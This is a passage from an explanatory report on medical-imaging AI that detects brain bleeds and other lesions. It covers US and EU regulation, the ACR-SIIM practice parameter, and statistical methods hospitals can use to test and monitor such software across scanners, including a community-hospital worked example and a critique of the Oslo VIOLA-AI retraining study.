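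A new type of device normally starts in class III, which requires premarket approval, the strictest route. The FDA can move the type to class II if it can set requirements, called special controls, that keep all devices of that type reasonably safe and effective. The FDA's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020) moved software that marks suspicious areas on medical images to class II. The special controls for this software are in section 892.2070 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The order names four uses, none involving CT: breast cancer on mammograms, breast lesions on ultrasound, and lung nodules and tooth decay on X-rays.

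Triage software has its own rule, section 892.2080, which covers products that notify clinicians of urgent scans without pointing to a location in the image. The FDA (2020) reviewed CuraRad-ICH, a hemorrhage product, under this rule. Triage software cannot remove scans from the reading list, and normal reading remains the default for every patient.

### What the US rules require on scanners

Both rules require the manufacturer's test data to contain enough cases from important subgroups to estimate performance in each one, with a confidence interval, for the intended patients and imaging equipment. Their examples include subgroups defined by how the images were taken. The labeling must describe compatible scanners and protocols and warn of situations in which the software may fail, such as poor image quality. It must also summarize further analyses by factors such as lesion characteristics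 and imaging equipment.

The rules require manufacturers of detection software to show that radiologists perform better with it. Manufacturers of triage software have to show effective triage, such as a shorter wait before a doctor reviews urgent scans, according to the text reproduced by the legal publisher FindLaw. Software could meet that requirement by speeding up review of the bleeds it flags while missing many others, so the triage rule also requires results for the software on its own, which are the figures that matter for sensitivity.

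Neither rule defines a sufficient number of cases, a minimum sensitivity for a subgroup or a maximum width for the confidence interval. CINA's interval for scanners with 9 to 16 detector rows ran from 49% to 95%, which is too wide for a hospital with an old scanner to decide whether the software is safe. Narrower intervals are feasible. If software found 63 of 70 bleeds in a subgroup (90%), the interval would run from about 80% to 96%.

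The rules also allow manufacturers to report results by lesion and by equipment separately. A summary could give sensitivity for small and large bleeds in one table and for GE and Philips scanners in another, without saying how many small bleeds were scanned on each make. The same omission made CINA's low figure on Philips scanners hard to interpret.

The FDA publishes a summary of the evidence for cleared products. Hospitals have few alternatives, since none of the companies that Weissflog and colleagues contacted disclosed its internal validation studies. The summary for Annalise's hemorrhage software, for example, gives sensitivity and specificity for thin and thick slices at stated thresholds, so a hospital that stores only 5 mm slices can look up the result that applies to it. But the Emory and Danish investigators compared their findings with a single overall sensitivity from the clearance,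 which made the gaps they found hard to explain.

### After clearance

When the FDA proposed the rule for detection software in 2018, one commenter asked it to add three requirements: data on performance in clinical use where necessary, periodic retraining of users, and a quality assurance process for each device. The FDA declined all three, explaining that it had regulated this kind of software for nearly 20 years without requiring such studies and had received no reports of problems with these devices in the previous ten years. It kept its general power to order surveillance under certain conditions, and said manufacturers should consider how to evaluate changes in performance over time.

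The lack of reports is weak evidence that the software kept working well, because a radiologist who finds a lesion the software missed has little reason to suspect a wider loss of sensitivity. The FDA's experience also came from the older uses listed in the order, so it provides little evidence of how well CT software works after a scanner update.

FDA has since drafted broader advice, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), on managing risk throughout a product's life and on the evidence a manufacturer should submit. It was still a draft in July 2026, and even a final version would contain only nonbinding recommendations. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* includes the final version on its B-list, which MedTech Dive, a trade news site, describes as documents the agency could finalize if resources allow. AI guidance is again among the agency's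 priorities for fiscal 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

Guidance on planned changes is further along. In a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer describes how it plans to change its software and test those changes. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes without a new submission. According to Yoo's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025), the agency issued initial guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024 and the final version on August 18, 2025. The December version was probably also final, and the August one a revision, because Nichols's *FDA Guidances on AI-Enabled Devices* (2025) listed the guidance as final in July. A separate document on change plans for medical devices in general was on the FDA's A-list for fiscal 2026.

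A change plan could help with scanner updates. The breast screening service in Scotland needed new thresholds from Kheiron after the software on its mammography machines changed. A US manufacturer with an authorized plan for this kind of recalibration could respond faster. But the plan covers changes to the AI, not to the hospital's scanner, so someone still has to notice that the images have changed. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, includes newer special controls for one type of quantitative imaging software. These require labeling about the change plan and a summary of the device's current performance. The rules for detection and triage software have no such requirement.

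The FDA's most recent proposals on monitoring concern generative AI, which produces text or other open-ended output. The FDA (2026) released a discussion paper on August 18 that asked for views on premarket evaluation and postmarket monitoring. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before such products go on sale in return for closer monitoring afterward. This would be a poor trade for detection software unless the monitoring included independent diagnoses.

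### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires software to perform reliably and repeatably in line with its intended use. It also requires manufacturers to collect and analyze data on a device's performance throughout its lifetime, which goes further than the US special controls. It sets no minimum sensitivity for any scanner type.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, which includes AI medical devices that an outside body must assess before they go on sale. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life, and the instructions for use must state the level of accuracy. Article 26 requires organizations that use the AI, such as hospitals, to monitor it according to the instructions. As far as they control the input data, they must also make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose.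 A hospital that lowers its CT dose or switches kernels arguably controls the input data, although the Act doesn't mention scanner settings. The duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply to medical devices.

### The ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter

The most specific advice for hospitals is a practice parameter for imaging AI that the American College of Radiology (ACR) wrote with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM). The ACR's Council approved it in May 2026, and the ACR (2026) describes it as the first of its kind. It covers choosing software, testing it before use, monitoring it and protecting patient privacy.

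The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)* became more detailed about scanners during drafting. An earlier draft asked practices to test AI on local data and to agree beforehand on what performance would be acceptable, but did not specify which scanners the data should come from. The resolution that went to the Council adds that the scans should come from a variety of manufacturers, models and protocols and should range in image quality. Where relevant, practices should include low-dose scans and images that other AI has processed. The test would then include images made with deep-learning reconstruction, although the document does not cover the reconstruction software itself.

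The monitoring section also became stricter. The draft called for a mechanism to track performance, while the resolution calls for continuous monitoring, with periodic reports on accuracy, drift, subgroup results and whether the right scans reach the software. That last check would catch a problem like the one at the hospital where software left 21.3% of eligible scans unanalyzed. Practices should also decide in advance who has authority to take a product offline.

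The committee also wants manufacturers to notify customers before releasing a new version, and encourages them to share results for relevant subgroups and to give the reason whenever the software rejects a scan. These requests aren't binding, but a hospital could make them conditions of its purchase contract.

The document gives no minimum number of scans. Suppose a hospital tests software on scans from three scanner models, with ten bleeds on each, and it finds nine on every model. The test includes a variety of equipment, as the committee asks, but the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity on each model runs from 56% to nearly 100%. The hospital would probably notice a complete failure on one scanner but could easily overlook a fall in sensitivity from 95% to 80%.

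In the preamble, the college calls the parameter an educational tool and says that nobody should use it to establish a legal standard of care. Doctors may depart from it when a patient's condition or a lack of resources justifies doing so.

### Medical physicists and recognition programs

Much of the technical work in the parameter falls to medical physicists, who already check the dose and image quality of scanners. They help to validate AI at each site and assess how a change of protocol or hardware affects it. For this work, the parameter refers them to the report of Task Group 273 of the American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM), which recommends best practices for AI in computer-aided diagnosis. *Artificial Intelligence-based Software*, a handbook chapter from the regulatory affairs society RAPS, also recommends the report to manufacturers, alongside the FDA's guidance on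 detection devices.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose work includes the safe medical use of radiation, released guidelines in 2025 for physicists who bring imaging AI into clinical use. The ACR-SIIM committee cites them on how to divide duties over a product's life, and gives physicists a role in deciding when a hospital should return to an earlier version of the software or retire it. Physicists in that role would need to know about scanner updates in advance, so hospitals would have to include them when scheduling updates.

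The ACR also runs ARCH-AI, a program that recognizes hospitals for following good practice. The ACR says it launched the program in 2024 and recognized the first sites outside the United States in 2026. Participants need a governance group, an inventory of their AI products, local acceptance testing and monitoring. AuntMinnie's *SIIM*, a report from the June 2026 SIIM meeting, describes plans for a formal accreditation program, which the ACR expects its Council to approve in spring 2027. A recognized hospital has a process for testing its AI, but the AI may still work less well on some of the hospital's scanners than on others.

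The college's catalogue of FDA-cleared products now also includes a calculator that predicts how a product will perform given how common the disease is among a hospital's patients. Staff can use it to anticipate false alarms but not scanner effects.

### Who should carry the burden

The ACR-SIIM committee leaves the final responsibility with practices and their doctors, who are liable for the care they give with AI. Involving them makes sense because only the hospital knows which scanners it uses, which series it sends to the software and when a technologist edited a protocol, and no manufacturer or regulator can check these things from a distance.

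AHRA's *ARCH-AI and Assess-AI*, an article for imaging managers, reports that many organizations discover gaps in acceptance testing and monitoring only after they have started using AI. It recommends the ACR's own programs as the remedy. A small hospital may have no data scientist and only occasional visits from a physicist, so the committee lets one person fill several roles and accepts help from vendors or regional partners. But it also expects manufacturers to stay out of a practice's discussions about whether to deploy their products.

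Even with extra staff, a small hospital may not see enough bleeds to test the AI on each of its scanners between updates. Manufacturers can collect scans from many hospitals, and they know the scores and thresholds that many products do not show to users.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers, argues in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful products and discourage investment. The comments concern generative AI, but testing each subgroup also adds time and expense for makers of detection software. The expense looks manageable for common findings. Four scanner manufacturers and two ranges of slice thickness make eight subgroups, so testing 70 bleeds in each would require 560. The Emory group collected 3,136 from one health system in a year. Rare diseases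 and unusual scanners would be much harder to cover.

There is therefore a strong case for making manufacturers measure sensitivity by scanner before sale, at least for common findings. Hospitals would still have to report changes to their equipment and confirm that the software receives the intended images. Pooling monitoring data across hospitals could fill part of the remaining gap. If ten hospitals with the same scanner model and protocol each contributed ten bleeds, and the software found 90 of the 100, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity would run from 82% to 95%, ignoring other differences between the hospitals. AuntMinnie reports that 26 health systems with 171 facilities had enrolled in the ACR's Assess-AI registry by June 2026. That may be enough to compare common scanner models, though the comparison would be limited by the registry's use of diagnoses taken from radiologists'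 reports.

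## How to test an algorithm across scanners

Several professional groups advise hospitals to test AI on their own scans before relying on it. Mahmood, Shukla-Dave and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence in medicine*, argue that hospitals should put a new AI tool through acceptance testing before clinical use and check it regularly afterward, as they would a new scanner. Their commentary introduces the work of an American Association of Physicists in Medicine task group on quality assurance for AI. Awais and Rehman (2026), in *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI*, propose that each hospital keep a performance profile of its AI, much as hospitals keep tables of which antibiotics work against their local bacteria. *ESR Essentials*, from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, recommends local validation even for products with the European CE mark.

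This advice doesn't specify most of the quantities, including how many scans showing disease a hospital needs from each scanner. The right-hand column of the table fills in some of them, but its entries are inferences from the evidence on slice thickness, motion and case mix, not published requirements.

| Step | Published advice | Inference from the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| List the equipment | Break results down by scanner, protocol and care setting (Awais and Rehman) | Include the reconstruction method and the series that the software receives |
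| Compare with the developer's data | Developers should disclose the equipment in their data (Mahmood and colleagues) | Treat a scanner group with few diseased scans as untested |
| Set a minimum | Agree on limits beforehand (Mahmood and colleagues; American College of Radiology) | Set a minimum sensitivity for each group and compare it with the low end of the confidence interval |
| Collect scans | Include varied equipment and image quality (American College of Radiology) | Take consecutive scans and keep those with motion |
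| Establish the diagnosis | Use expert review, follow-up scans or outcomes (Awais and Rehman) | Hide the AI's output from the readers and give them the thinnest slices |
| Report | Give results for each subgroup (Awais and Rehman) | Give intervals, lesion sizes and every rejected scan |

### Listing the images and comparing them with the developer's

A year of DICOM metadata will show which scanners, software versions, protocols, kernels and slice thicknesses a hospital uses. The metadata should come from the series sent to the AI, which may differ from the one radiologists read. Under the ACR-SIIM practice parameter, practices should document the rules that route scans to each product, so the hospital should have a record of which series the AI receives.

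A hospital that sees 480 bleeds a year across ten combinations of scanner and protocol would average only 48 bleeds per combination. It therefore has to merge combinations that produce similar images. The evidence for an effect on sensitivity is strongest for slice thickness, so scans with thick and thin slices should stay in separate groups.

The next step is to find each group in the developer's validation data, but published descriptions are often too coarse for this. The newer prototype in *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm*, for instance, was trained on about 28,000 head CT series from six sites in the United States, Canada and India. Slices were 1 to 5 mm thick, and 45% of the series came from Siemens scanners. A hospital with an old Philips scanner can't tell from this whether any of the rest came from a scanner like its own.

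To judge how well an algorithm works on its scanner, a hospital needs to know how many diseased scans in the validation data came from similar equipment, and what share of them the algorithm found. Training scans do not show this. The CINA study, for example, had so few bleeds from scanners with 9 to 16 detector rows that a hospital with such a scanner should regard the software as untested on it.

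### Setting the minimum sensitivity

A hospital that sets its minimum sensitivity after seeing the results may be tempted to accept whatever the product achieved. The right minimum depends on how the hospital uses the software. A missed flag causes little delay if a radiologist reads every scan within the hour, but it could delay a patient's diagnosis by several hours if unflagged scans wait until morning.

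*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, recommends comparing local results with those in the regulatory documents. It puts more weight on predictive values than on sensitivity and specificity, because radiologists experience predictive values directly. This emphasis makes sense for false alarms but not for missed disease. Suppose 8% of scans show a bleed and specificity is 95%. If sensitivity falls from 95% to 80%, the software misses four times as many bleeds, but the share of negative results that are correct falls only from 99.5% to 98.2%.

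A simple rule is to pass a scanner group if the whole 95% confidence interval for sensitivity lies above the minimum, and to fail it if the whole interval lies below. Otherwise the result is undecided and the hospital needs more scans.

A test should include enough scans that a good product is likely to pass. *Deep Learning-Based Algorithm for Automatic Detection of Pulmonary Embolism* calculated that 137 scans with clots were needed to show a sensitivity of at least 80%, based on an expected sensitivity of 90%. By the usual formula, that number gives software with a true sensitivity of 90% about a 90% chance of passing.

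A less demanding sample-size calculation can produce a test that good software often fails. *Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Program*, a study of stomach cancer on endoscopy, gives 68 as the minimum number of cancers for an expected sensitivity of 85% and a lower limit of 75%. With 68 cancers, the program must find at least 58 to pass, which it would do only slightly more than half the time if its true sensitivity were 85%. The investigators doubled their target to 136, partly to provide a safety margin.

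### Collecting scans and establishing the diagnosis

The safest sample is every eligible scan from a fixed period, including those with motion, metal or poor positioning. Building such a sample takes time. Kiefer and colleagues needed just over five months to collect 52 bleeds in Erlangen.

The hospital can run the software silently during this period, hiding its output from radiologists. Mahmood and colleagues recommend a trial before clinical use to keep an unproven tool from influencing care. *Does It Work, Help, and Stay?* (2025) describes a similar sequence of offline testing on the hospital's data, a limited trial, and then full deployment. Silent running also keeps the radiologists' reports independent of the software until the hospital switches the alerts on.

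Reports alone are an imperfect reference. In the study of the two hemorrhage prototypes, an extra radiologist reviewed scans where the AI and the report disagreed, and confirmed 12 bleeds that the original radiologists had missed or not recorded. Without this review, these correct detections would have counted as false alarms. But the investigators did not review scans where both were negative.

Ideally, two experts would read every scan without seeing the AI's output and settle disagreements with follow-up scans or MRI. They should have the thinnest slices available, even if the software receives thick ones. Few hospitals can do this for thousands of scans, so most will have to combine full review of suspicious scans with a random sample of the rest.

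For each group, the test report should give how many scans with disease were flagged, missed and rejected, and the sensitivity by lesion size. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Radiology* reviewed 16 sets of guidelines for published studies. Thirteen covered the reference standard and 13 covered external or independent testing, so a hospital can take much of its report's structure from them.

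### What pairing adds

Most hospitals have too few scans showing disease to compare an algorithm's sensitivity across manufacturers, so developers should run these comparisons. They should also obtain raw data from each manufacturer's scanners and reconstruct each scan with different kernels, slice thicknesses and reconstruction methods.

Suppose a developer tests a new reconstruction method on 100 lesions. The software finds 95 with the old method and 89 with the new one, having lost six lesions and gained none. If the method made no difference, each of the six would have been equally likely to be found only with the old method or only with the new one. The chance that all six would go the same way, in either direction, is

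p = 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.03.

If the 95% and 89% came from two separate groups of 100 patients each, an ordinary comparison of the two percentages would give p = 0.12.

A paired test needs more than the totals. If the software lost eight lesions and gained two, it would still find six fewer, but p would be 0.11. Investigators should report losses and gains separately.

For example, the older hemorrhage prototype detected 80 bleeds and the newer one detected 91. The investigators mention 80 bleeds that both detected, so the newer version apparently found 11 more and missed none that the older one had found. A paired test gives a p-value of 0.001, whereas treating the results as two separate groups would give 0.04.

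Even if the software lost none of 100 lesions, the true loss could be as high as 3.6%. A better design is a noninferiority test, which sets the largest acceptable loss in advance and tests whether the true loss is smaller. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* used one to compare routine reading with AI-assisted reading of the same cases.

Pairing is rarely practical for comparing two scanners, because few patients are scanned on both. Developers can instead test an algorithm on a scanner left out of its training, as Amirian and colleagues did with their phantom data. They found that accuracy rose with the number of scanners used in training. They warn that scanners from the same manufacturer produce similar images, which can bias the result. A stricter test would leave out all of one manufacturer's scanners.

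With this evidence from the developer, the hospital only has to check that its own images fall within the range the developer tested and that the software works on them as expected. If the hospital plans to change the kernel or reconstruction method, it can ask technologists to save each scan with both the old and new settings for a few months, making both versions before the scanner deletes that scan's raw data.

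Soliman proposes simulating changes in noise and slice thickness as a cheaper test, which community hospitals could run on stored scans alongside routine scanner checks. But the baseline sensitivity in his experiment was implausibly low, so a hospital should first confirm that the algorithm reaches the expected sensitivity on the unaltered scans. Even then, simulated changes are better for finding weaknesses than for approving a new protocol.

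### A community hospital's test

Consider a community hospital that takes 6,000 head CT scans a year, of which 8% show a bleed. A quarter of the scans come from an older scanner. If bleeds are equally common on both scanners, the older one produces

6,000 × 0.25 × 0.08 = 120

scans with bleeds in a year. Suppose the software finds 106 of them. Its sensitivity is 88%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 81 to 93%.

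If the hospital set its minimum at 80%, the software narrowly passes on the older scanner, but with a minimum of 85% the result is still undecided after a full year. To meet the 80% minimum, the software must find at least 105 of the 120 bleeds, and even a product with a true sensitivity of 90% would fail to do this about 15% of the time.

Now suppose the software finds 335 of the 360 bleeds on the newer scanner, a sensitivity of 93% (interval 90 to 95%). The difference between the scanners could be due to chance (p = 0.10). It could also be as large as 11 percentage points, so the hospital should not conclude that the scanners perform equally well.

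The reference diagnosis may be the harder problem. At five minutes per scan, one expert would need 125 hours to read all 1,500 scans from the older machine. The hospital could instead review only the scans with a positive report or software result. With a specificity of 95%, these would be the 120 bleeds and 69 false alarms, or 189 scans. An expert could then read a random 300 of the remaining 1,311 scans. Reading both groups would take about 41 hours.

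The confidence interval does not include the uncertainty from this shortcut. Even if the 300 scans contain no bleeds, the other 1,011 could contain up to about 14. With 14 more bleeds, sensitivity would be 106 / 134 = 79%, just below the minimum. The hospital can reduce this uncertainty by sampling more scans or by checking whether patients with negative reports later returned with a bleed.

Hospitals often do much smaller tests. In *Radiology Staff Experiences With Integrating Artificial Intelligence Into Radiology Practice*, a radiologist at a Swedish hospital describes reviewing between 100 and 1,000 local cases before using an AI system. If 8% of those cases showed disease, the test would include only 8 to 80 positive scans across all scanners. Such a test may uncover routing errors or a complete failure on one scanner, but not a moderate loss of sensitivity.

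### Pooled, shared and enriched samples

Three hospitals with the same older scanner and protocol could together collect 120 bleeds in four months instead of a year. But the combined result would describe their average, so a problem at one of them could go unnoticed. The pooled sample would also be less informative because bleeds from the same hospital are correlated. With 40 bleeds per hospital and a within-hospital correlation of 0.02, the 120 bleeds would provide about as much information as 67 independent ones.

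Registries such as Assess-AI make it easier to pool data, but hospitals that volunteer for a registry may have better-maintained equipment than those that do not. The registry's averages could therefore overstate how well an algorithm performs at other hospitals.

A shared test set lets hospitals compare products on identical scans. Its main weakness is that developers may have trained on it, as many have on the public hemorrhage competition data. *Development and Application of a Standardized Testset*, which concerns AI for eye disease, adds that public datasets usually predate the product being tested and may not match the setting where doctors use it. An independent body could keep the scans secret, run each product itself, and add images from new scanners every year. Even a well-kept test set would not show whether one hospital's scanner has an unusual protocol.

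In an enriched sample, investigators deliberately include a higher proportion of scans showing disease than they would see in daily practice. For the clot-detection study, a teleradiology company searched reports from 228 US sites to find roughly equal numbers of positive and negative scans. The community hospital could search three years of reports and find about 360 bleeds imaged on its older scanner, without waiting for new cases, provided the protocol had not changed.

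Enrichment does not bias sensitivity if the selected bleeds are typical, but a report search tends to find bleeds that radiologists described plainly. It can miss faint or doubtful ones, which makes the measured sensitivity too high. *Systematic scoping review of external validation studies of AI pathology models* recommends following such studies with tests on patients as they arrive. Hospitals can also reduce the bias by including every bleed from a fixed period and sending uncertain reports for expert review instead of discarding them.

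### When to test again

Mahmood and colleagues recommend a yearly assessment for high-risk AI, in which they include triage and diagnostic tools. They also advise hospitals to consider retesting after changes in equipment, software, workflow or patients. Awais and Rehman also recommend watching for unexpected errors and disagreement between the AI and radiologists.

A hospital should keep its test scans so that it can retest the AI after an upgrade. In *Clinical evaluation and regression test of a commercial deep‐learning auto‐segmentation model*, Barati, Duan and colleagues recommend that institutions keep their own benchmark sets for AI that outlines organs before radiotherapy, and describe how to use them after upgrades. Stored scans can show whether a new version of the AI behaves differently, but not how a new scanner affects it. The right retest therefore depends on what changed. The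 table pairs each change with a test, and these pairings are inferences.

| Change | Suitable retest |
|---|---|
| New version of the AI | Run both versions on the stored scans and count losses and gains |
| New kernel, slice thickness or reconstruction method | Reconstruct new scans both ways and compare |
| New scanner, detector or X-ray tube | Scan a phantom, then collect consecutive patient scans |
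| Edited protocol name or routing rule | Check the next day's scans to see which series the AI analyzed |
| New clinic or patient group | Collect scans from those patients, with lesion sizes |
| Unexplained shift in flags, scores or metadata | Find the cause, then choose the test that fits it |

A full retest after every minor update would be impractical, because the community hospital sees only ten bleeds a month on its older scanner and a retest takes a year. After a small update, a phantom scan can show whether noise or sharpness has changed. If neither has changed and the software still receives the right series, the hospital can reasonably continue with closer monitoring. If either has changed, the hospital should ask the developer for paired results with the new images.

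### Responding to a failed test

Before changing anything, staff should compare the size and age of the lesions across scanners to judge whether a difference in sensitivity is more likely to come from the patients or the images. They should also check for rejected scans and wrongly routed series, which are often easier to fix than the algorithm.

Sending thinner slices is the simplest remedy if the scanner can produce them and the developer has tested the software on them. Annalise's hemorrhage software, for example, found more subdural and epidural bleeds on thin slices than on thick ones. Changing the kernel may be just as easy, and the physicist can look for the kernel that best matches the developer's images. Either change alters the software's input, so the software needs retesting.

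**Restricting the software to certain scanners.** The community hospital could use the software only on its newer scanner. Radiologists would have to know which scans the AI had not analyzed, or they might take the lack of an alert as a negative result. The software found 106 bleeds on the older scanner, and similar patients would no longer move up the reading list. Triage software with a sensitivity of 88% may be better than none, as long as radiologists do not assume that a scan without an alert is negative.

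**Resetting the threshold.** This works best when the images have lowered all scores without removing information, and the Mia case shows that a change of scanner software can require it. The cost is more false alarms. *Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence for Abnormality Detection in High-volume Neuroimaging* gives results for an early Qure.ai algorithm at two thresholds on the same 491 scans:

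| Threshold | Bleeds found, of 205 | Sensitivity | False alarms, of 286 | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 168 | 82.0% | 30 | 89.5% |
| Low | 194 | 94.6% | 83 | 71.0% |

In those scans, 42% of which showed a bleed, the lower threshold found 26 more bleeds and produced 53 more false alarms, or about two for each additional bleed. On the community hospital's older scanner, where 8% of scans show a bleed, the same change would find about 15 more bleeds a year and produce about 256 more false alarms, or about 17 for each additional bleed.

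A product with very few false alarms has more room for a lower threshold. In *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan*, software for detecting strokes caused by blocked arteries missed 82 cases and raised two false alarms, giving a sensitivity of 59.2% and a specificity of 99.8%. A lower threshold would be worth testing for this software, though some early strokes may not be visible on CT at any threshold.

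Many hospitals can't adjust an algorithm's threshold themselves. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* reports that two commercial products could not be recalibrated for the study site because scores and adjustable thresholds were not available for both. A hospital that can adjust the threshold should choose it on one set of scans and measure sensitivity on another, since the chosen value will fit the first set partly by chance.

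Harmonization makes scans from different sources more alike before the algorithm analyzes them. Amirian and colleagues describe resampling all images to the same voxel size as a basic form of harmonization. More complex methods use neural networks to imitate another scanner's image texture. Such a network could smooth away a faint bleed, so the hospital or developer should run the detection software on the original and converted versions of the same scans showing disease and count the detections lost and gained.

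**Retraining on local data** could adapt an algorithm to an unfamiliar scanner, but it produces a different algorithm. Awais and Rehman distinguish it from local validation, which they expect of every hospital, and from threshold changes, which a product's specifications may allow. Retraining will almost always require the vendor's involvement and regulatory review. The new version also needs testing on scans that were not used to train it, and on the hospital's other scanners, where it may have become worse.

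**Withdrawing the software.** Mahmood and colleagues agree that a hospital may reject a tool that fails its acceptance criteria. If a new version caused the failure, the hospital may be able to return to the previous one. Withdrawal is the right choice when sensitivity is clearly below the minimum on most of the hospital's scans and no remedy has worked.

### Local retraining in Oslo

A Norwegian hospital has tried retraining its own hemorrhage algorithm, VIOLA-AI. *Examining Deployment and Refinement of the VIOLA-AI Intracranial Hemorrhage Model* (Liu, Nesvold and colleagues, 2025) describes its use at two Oslo sites from June to August 2024. In that time, 2,167 patients had head scans on six Siemens and GE scanners, and radiologists reported 154 bleeds. The result images carried a notice that the software was not approved for clinical use.

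Radiologists reviewed the output and corrected the outlines of bleeds, including some that earlier versions had missed. The team then used 40 of these newly annotated scans to fine-tune the algorithm.

| Version | Scans with bleeds used in training | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 public | 79.2% | 80.7% | 0.873 |
| 2 | Added 152 public and 206 local | 83.1% | 88.7% | 0.913 |
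| 3 | Added 40 newly annotated local | 90.3% | 89.3% | 0.949 |

Version 3 found 139 of the 154 bleeds, up from 128 for version 2. This is an encouraging gain from only 40 additional training scans, but it may overstate the benefit of adding them. The 40 scans came from the same three-month period as the 154 test scans, and Liu and colleagues do not say that they kept the two groups separate. If they trained version 3 on 11 of the 26 bleeds that version 2 had missed, and it then recognized them, that alone would account for the gain.

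Specificity is also hard to interpret. The team measured it on only 150 scans without bleeds, chosen because earlier versions had tended to raise false alarms on them. This makes the specificity lower than it would be on ordinary scans and puts the earlier versions at a disadvantage. The paper reports using the same 150 scans in a second test set, yet version 2 had a specificity of 88.7% in this set and 94.0% in the second. The same algorithm with the same threshold should give the same result on the same scans, so the settings or the scans must have differed.

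A selected sample can overstate an algorithm's sensitivity. The second test set contained 70 bleeds, half of them from a public collection, and the team used it to choose which version to deploy. Version 3 found all 70, compared with 90.3% of the bleeds from the three-month deployment.

The algorithm might have caught some of the missed bleeds without retraining. Liu and colleagues show examples that it had located but scored at about 0.2 to 0.4, below its threshold of 0.5. A lower threshold would have caught these but also produced more false alarms.

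The study does not report results by scanner. The six scanners averaged only 26 bleeds each, too few to show whether retraining helped on all of them. A stronger test would run all three versions of the algorithm on every scan from the following months, keep those scans out of training, and count the detections gained and lost between versions on each scanner.
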